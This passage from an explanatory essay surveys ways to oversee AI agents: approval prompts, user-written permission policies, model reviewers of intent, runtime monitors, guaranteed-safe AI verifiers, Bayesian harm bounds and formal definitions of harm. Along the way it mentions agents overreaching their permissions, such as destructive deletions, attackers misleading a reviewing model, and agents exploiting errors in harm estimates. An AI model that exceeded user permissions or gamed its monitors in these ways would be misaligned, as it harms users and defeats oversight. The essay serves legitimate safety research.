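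People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where those who judged every action saw plain descriptions such as "Read private messages" instead of commands. These participants, who did not work in software, blocked about 60% of overreaching actions and wrongly stopped about 6% of required ones. But they judged only 18 actions, seven of them overreaching, so they had more reason to stay alert than a developer who faces hundreds of harmless prompts.

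Asking a person to review fewer commands can therefore catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this by modelling a reviewer who tires. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If a person catches 17% of dangerous commands when prompts are few and 5% when they are many, a filter that keeps prompts few will increase the number caught as long as it sends the person more than about 29% of the dangerous commands (5 ÷ 17).

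### The case for policies that people write

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved because only they know what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would accept, and a better model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. They add that an attacker might mislead the reviewing model as well as the agent. A rule such as "read only files in /project" avoids both problems because software can apply it without guessing.

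They support this with a survey of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 accepted written policies. They found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, which they treat as evidence that such checks are not reliable enough. Auto mode, which is such a check, has since become standard in Claude Code, one of the products they discuss, so the survey no longer supports their case. Their argument about missing information does not depend on the survey.

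Wang and colleagues accept that today's approval prompts work badly and want better ways for people to state their wishes. Writing policies also has problems. Developers often put security rules in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, but *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that few of these rules match a built-in permission control. For example, "Never commit secrets" concerns the content of a file, which no permission pattern inspects, so the rule works only if the model follows it.

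People may also put off deciding what an agent is allowed to do. In the study of user-written policies, 35 participants set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. Policy writers fell short in blocking overreach by 20 percentage points in the full sample of 113 people, compared with 25 points in the early sample.

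Yang and colleagues' results suggest a more limited role for the user. One sentence about a specific task supplied what the reviewer lacked, without the user having to watch each action. The user still has to think of the right limit, and the agent could help by asking about it before starting. Users' control over the reviewer also matters. Michael and Roesner found that the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents was often a model reviewer that users could barely control. Auto mode lets users edit the list of trusted services, the blocking rules and the exceptions.

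### Judging intent

Even a careful user leaves some wishes unstated, so the reviewer has to estimate them. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that a reviewer can only ever estimate whether an action matches the user's intent. They treat whether the action follows the rules as a separate question, which software can answer. For example, it can check that a payment is within budget and confirm afterwards that it was. Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe it directly, even later. User feedback is a poor substitute because users may forgive an action they never wanted if the result is good. Bhatia and Neuman therefore recommend that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score for intent, marked as uncertain.

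The argument holds for hard cases but is too strong for easy ones. A user who asked for help with local branches can reliably say that they did not want the remote ones deleted. Developers can use such answers to measure a reviewer's errors, as Anthropic did with actions that employees had denied. The measured error rates depend on how accurate those answers are, which is another reason to treat the 17% as approximate.

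Bhatia and Neuman also want reviewers to demand more confidence before actions that nobody can reverse. A simple calculation shows why. Let q be the estimated probability that an action exceeds what the user wants, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of stopping it if it does not. Stopping is better on average when

q × H > (1 − q) × C.

If a mistaken stop costs $1 and restoring a deleted file also costs $1, the reviewer should stop a deletion when q, the probability that the deletion is harmful, is above 50%. If the file has no backup and losing it would cause $99 of harm, the reviewer should stop the deletion when q is above 1%.

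Stopping an agent can lose the user money even when it is the correct decision. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an assistant that pays a deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor ends the process, which protects the user's privacy but loses the deposit. They propose that the system explain the choice to the user before ending the process, since some people would rather hand over the documents.

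### What Rice's theorem rules out

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) use Rice's theorem to argue that reliable checks on agents are mathematically impossible. Bhatia and Neuman mention this argument but make a weaker claim, which they write "does not rest on that result".

Rice's theorem concerns what programs compute, regardless of how they are written. Let φₚ be the function that program p computes, which is undefined on any input that makes p run forever. Let S be a set that contains some but not all computable functions. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program p whether φₚ is in S.

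The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved this impossible. Suppose S does not contain the function that is undefined everywhere. (If it does, the same proof works for the functions outside S.) Let q be a program whose function is in S. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and then, if M stops, runs q on its own input. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as q, which is in S. If M runs forever, the new program's function is undefined everywhere, so it is not in S. Deciding whether the new program's function is in S would therefore also decide whether M stops on w.

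Shi and colleagues apply this reasoning to an agent that simulates M on w and deletes every file on the machine if and only if M halts. A verifier that could always predict whether an agent will break its permissions would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists. They conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

The theorem is sound, but this conclusion does not follow from it. A harness can refuse the agent's attempt to delete the directory without having predicted it, so the deletion never happens, whether or not M stops. Schneider's monitors work this way.

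Programs can also be checked before they run if the checker may reject some harmless ones. A check is sound if every program it accepts has the desired property. TACIT's compiler rejects a program if any line uses a capability the program does not hold, even if that line could never run. The compiler therefore rejects some harmless programs, but it never has to solve the halting problem. Restricting what programs can do makes checking easier. If a program has no loops and contains five payments of at most $10 each, adding the five limits proves that it cannot spend more than $50.

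The theorem does limit a reviewer that predicts a script's effects by reading it. No person or model can be right about every possible script, though they may be right about nearly all the scripts they review. Caper avoids having to predict by running the command once with a time limit, which shows what happened in that run but not what the script would do in others.

Most of the reviewers' errors described here have a simpler cause. Whether a file belongs to the user, or whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, is easy to determine from the right record. The reviewer gets it wrong because it lacks that record or nobody told it that the answer mattered.

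## Proposals to bound harm itself

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and reviewers judge its actions one at a time. Some researchers want to limit the consequences of those actions directly, for example by blocking any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming someone. Such a limit would apply to a defamatory email even if the agent had permission to send it. Enforcing the limit requires defining harm and predicting what each action will do.

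### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of each output of an AI system. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. This guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. It does not depend on understanding how the AI system works inside, so the system could be an ordinary language model.

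A verifier needs a world model to check outcomes, such as whether a message will cause somebody to lose their job. Without one, it can only check how outputs relate to inputs, as CapScope does when it tests a file path.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers, for example, range from ad hoc testing to proofs short enough for people to read. The minimum the researchers want is a verifier that can run for a limited time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Testing an agent on a few hundred emails falls well short of this minimum.

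### The three parts applied to one email

Suppose an agent may write to a company's personnel office, and it drafts the message "Sam took $200 from the till on Friday."

The world model would have to give the probability that Sam took the money. It would also have to predict who will read the message, whether they will check it, and what they will do to Sam if they believe it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate those effects where feasible, so the model would have to include a reader who forwards the message to Sam's next employer.

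The specification would have to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. Firing Sam is presumably unacceptable if the theft never happened, but may be acceptable if it did. The specification would also have to set a tolerable level of risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally decide through collective deliberation. If the tolerable risk is 0.1% and the verifier can only show that the risk is below 3%, the system blocks the email.

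Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem, how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They acknowledge that the specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler substitute, such as a ban on hostile words, can fail once an AI system optimises against it.

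One proposal is to give the model a set of possible human reactions and require the specification to hold for all of them, which avoids having to predict exactly how people behave. For an email accusing someone, the set has to include a personnel officer who believes the accusation without checking. The verifier would then have to block every accusation it could not prove true.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

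The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through a £59 million programme, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page, that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of the paper above, directed the programme until Nora Ammann took over.

ARIA first wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI systems to do this. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were likely to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to verification tools, and later dropped a planned second round of projects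 on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The programme's published results are mostly theory and early applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is still building and testing its systems with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed and others as active, with funding still open for cybersecurity. None of these accounts describes a finished AI system with a guarantee against harm.

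Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Ammann cites good evidence that this kind of work can succeed. Verified software from HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, held up when testers attacked it on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a firewall controls which network traffic gets through, so verifying one strengthens a limit on what an agent can reach, not a limit on harm itself.

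### A cautious estimate of the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how a verifier could work when nobody knows which world model is right. It keeps several models, called theories, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. Each theory τ also has a weight, which the verifier updates as it collects data D:

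P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

A theory's weight thus depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it predicted the data. Here is an example with three theories about how the personnel office will treat the email about Sam:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office checks every accusation | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The office checks most accusations | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
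| The office believes what it reads | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The weighted average chance of harm is 4.27%, so a verifier that blocks actions above 5% would let the email through. But if the third theory is right, the chance is 40%. A cautious verifier uses that figure and blocks the email.

Using the highest chance of harm given by any conceivable theory would block almost everything, because some far-fetched theory will always predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose two ways to find a theory that is both cautious and plausible. The simpler one selects the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses its chance of harm, which here is the third theory's 0.4.

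The other method sorts the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it, then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. The second theory has weight 0.2 and the combined weight is 0.9, so it stays only if α is at most 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. The third has weight 0.1 and the combined weight is 1, so it stays only if α is at most 0.1.

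| α | Theories kept | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | All three | 0.4 |
| Above 0.1 and up to about 0.22 | First two | 0.01 |
| Above about 0.22 | First only | 0.001 |

The choice of α can therefore change the answer by a factor of 400. The guarantee holds only if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. If all three theories start with equal weights and δ is 5%, α must be below about 0.017, so the verifier keeps all three theories and blocks the email. Setting α to 0.15 would let the email through, but δ would have to exceed 45%, which is too high for a useful guarantee.

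### What the Bayesian bound assumes

Both methods assume that the true theory is on the list and started with some weight. The simpler method also assumes that no two theories are identical and that the observations are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Under these conditions, Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations the cautious value is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The result does not include a number of observations that would be enough.

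Emails do not fit these conditions well. A personnel officer who has received one false accusation will probably read the next one differently, so the observations are not independent. The method with α allows for this dependence, and its bound holds at every moment and for every action considered, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee still requires the true theory to be on the list, and probably none of the three theories about the office is exactly right. The office might check accusations against managers but believe those against cashiers. If so, the guarantee does not apply, and 0.4 could be too low. Bengio and colleagues list the use of partial theories as an open problem. Another open problem is that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimate of harm.

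The verifier also has to learn about harm from data, and harm to a reputation often leaves no record. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. The predictions are the same as long as harm is recorded correctly, so the data cannot show which theory is right. If Sam misses a promotion because of the email and never learns why, the lack of a complaint would count as evidence that the email was harmless.

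They tested the methods on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the verifier blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the verifier seldom blocked anything, and explosions were frequent.

Even a verifier that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit on risk was 10% per action. Over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If an agent sends 1,000 emails, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful email is about 63%. A limit on harm therefore needs a running total across actions, as a trading limit does.

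### Two formal definitions of harm

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to others. Two papers from 2022 formally define harm by comparing what happened with an alternative.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the result of an action a with what would have happened under a default action ā. The harm in context x with outcome y is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

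where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and U measures how well off the person is. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off, so benefits in other cases cannot cancel the harm.

In their medical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but compared with no treatment, the first has an expected harm of 0 and the second 0.1, because half of the patients that treatment 2 kills would have lived without it.

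Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** the person ends up below the default, so u(o) < d, where o is the actual outcome.
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The paper's test of causation may hold other facts fixed while changing the action. The paper also defines strict harm, which requires that the alternative action would not have left the person even worse off. For example, a self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a worse crash can harm its passenger without strictly harming them.

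### A true report that costs someone a job

Suppose an engineer, Priya, signed off a lift inspection that she never carried out. An agent emails her manager an accurate account, and the company fires her. Let her well-being be 1 if she keeps her job with a clean record, 0.5 if she gets a formal warning and 0 if she loses her job. The two definitions then give these results:

| Baseline | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
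|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports her, and she keeps her job | Harm of 1 | Harm, with d = 1 |
| Someone talks to her first, and she gets a warning | Harm of 0.5 | Harm, with d = 0.5 |
| Staff must send such reports, and she loses her job | No harm | No harm, with d = 0 |

The email and its result are the same in every row, so only the baseline changes the verdict. Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues write that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever applies the definition. People who disagree about harm can use the formulas to state their disagreement precisely, but not to settle it. A developer would have to choose a baseline for each kind of message before a verifier could use either definition.

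Neither formula includes a term for whether the report is true. A false report that led to Priya losing her job would also score 1 against the first baseline. Truth can affect the verdict only through the choice of baseline, since treating a false report as normal procedure would be unreasonable. Each definition also covers only one person at a time, so weighing Priya's job against the safety of people who use the lift would require another rule.

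Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on how a definition handles causation. Suppose an auditor would have exposed Priya the next day if the agent had not, and the company would have fired her then. With sending no email as the baseline, the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because she loses her job either way. Their alternative formula, which ignores the email's effect on the auditor, gives a harm of 1. Beckers and colleagues find harm with d = 1, because their test can hold fixed the fact that the auditor did not expose her.

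Each group criticises the other's baseline. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is a default action, normal practice is harmless by definition, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the drug causes a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default in that case is no treatment. They also object that if the baseline is a default level of well-being, one person's kindness can cancel the harm someone else did. If a friend found Priya an equally good job the same day, her well-being would return to d, and the email would count as harmless. That objection is sound, since a victim of theft has been harmed even if a stranger replaces the money.

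Ammann's thesis for ARIA gives an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of a specification. With this baseline, the true report about Priya counts as harmful. An agent that fails to warn a clinic about a patient's allergy does no harm by this measure, so the bound would favour silence in both cases.

### Penalties for changing the world

An older line of research tried to avoid defining harm by penalising agents for large side effects of any kind. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as doing nothing:

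penalty = average over situations s of max{0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s)},

where R measures how easily the agent can get to s. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because no situation with an intact vase is reachable any more.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a set of unrelated goals. It adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing:

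penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent can expect to do at goal i. The early tests of both methods used small simulated worlds.

Either penalty could discourage the PocketOS deletion, which made many situations unreachable and would have left an agent less able to do most jobs involving that data. A two-sentence defamatory message about Sam would score close to zero on attainable utility preservation, because the agent could still write files, book travel and send mail as well as before. The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities and doesn't count the damage to Sam's.

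The relative reachability score depends on how the designers describe a situation. If the description covers only the computer, the message adds one item to the sent folder, just as a harmless message would. If it also covers what people know, the agent can never again reach a situation in which the personnel office has not heard the accusation. But a meeting invitation is also irreversible in this sense, because its reader cannot be made to forget it. The designers could give extra weight to people's reputations, but that would mean listing harms again.

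Dalrymple and colleagues mention a stricter condition, that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. This would rule out defamatory emails, but also most other emails, since people usually write them to influence the reader.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes two main objections to proving that an AI system is safe in the real world. The first is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. The second is that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain.

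Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but expects the next decade to bring more powerful adversaries and AI systems much better at mathematics. The difficulty of finding proofs has long been a serious obstacle, and better mathematics would reduce it, but it would help less with missing data, such as whether Sam took the money.

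Some proponents also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which every statement that holds in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The theorem guarantees a proof of safety only if safety holds in all models of the axioms, and nobody has axioms that imply, for example, that a particular manager will ignore a rumour.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that some proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

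Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. This is an honest guarantee, but it can be weak. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

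Proponents also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This argument is reasonable for an AI system trying to seize power, but it does not apply to defamation, because an agent can ruin someone's reputation without predicting the world well.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This helps even with the email about Sam. If a developer writes down the assumption that the personnel office checks accusations, somebody can ask the office whether it does, though the guarantee still depends on the answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the match between the verified model and the real system as a key test of formal evidence.

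Max Tegmark, another co-author, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. The comparison supports requiring numbers, but drug companies get theirs mainly from trials on people rather than from proofs about the human body. A trial also needs an agreed list of bad outcomes, and lawmakers have not yet agreed on one for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, the first being the need to define the harms and acceptable risks.

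### Where good models exist

The three-part approach works best for systems whose rules people wrote. Omohundro notes that effective verification techniques already exist for software, operating systems and chips. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes how the company Harmonic recently used an AI agent to speed up a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. The agent proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The short specification requires only that the two versions give the same answer for every input, and the programming language's rules serve as the world model.

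Engineers have also written good models by hand for some physical systems, such as aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they can measure speeds, distances and braking times. These models hold only under stated conditions, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a self-driving car to monitor those conditions and switch to a backup system when they are not met. A pharmaceutical supply chain is harder to model because it depends on people's decisions as well as on measurable quantities such as stock levels and delivery times. For example, a buyer who hears a rumour of a shortage may order twice the usual amount.

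Nobody has a comparable model of how a particular person will react to a particular message. The reaction depends on what the reader already believes, who else has spoken to them and how their day is going. A company could study past reports and find that, say, 3% of them led to a dismissal. That average would help a reviewer decide which messages to check first, but it would not be an upper bound on the chance that the next report leads to a dismissal. The company also could not improve the estimate by sending false accusations as a test.

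Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using strong models for the engineered parts of a system and weaker ones for its dealings with people. A developer could prove that the agent that writes to the personnel office sends messages only to that office, and that a person must approve any message naming an employee before it is sent. These proofs would not establish whether Sam took the money, so the approver would still have to find that out.
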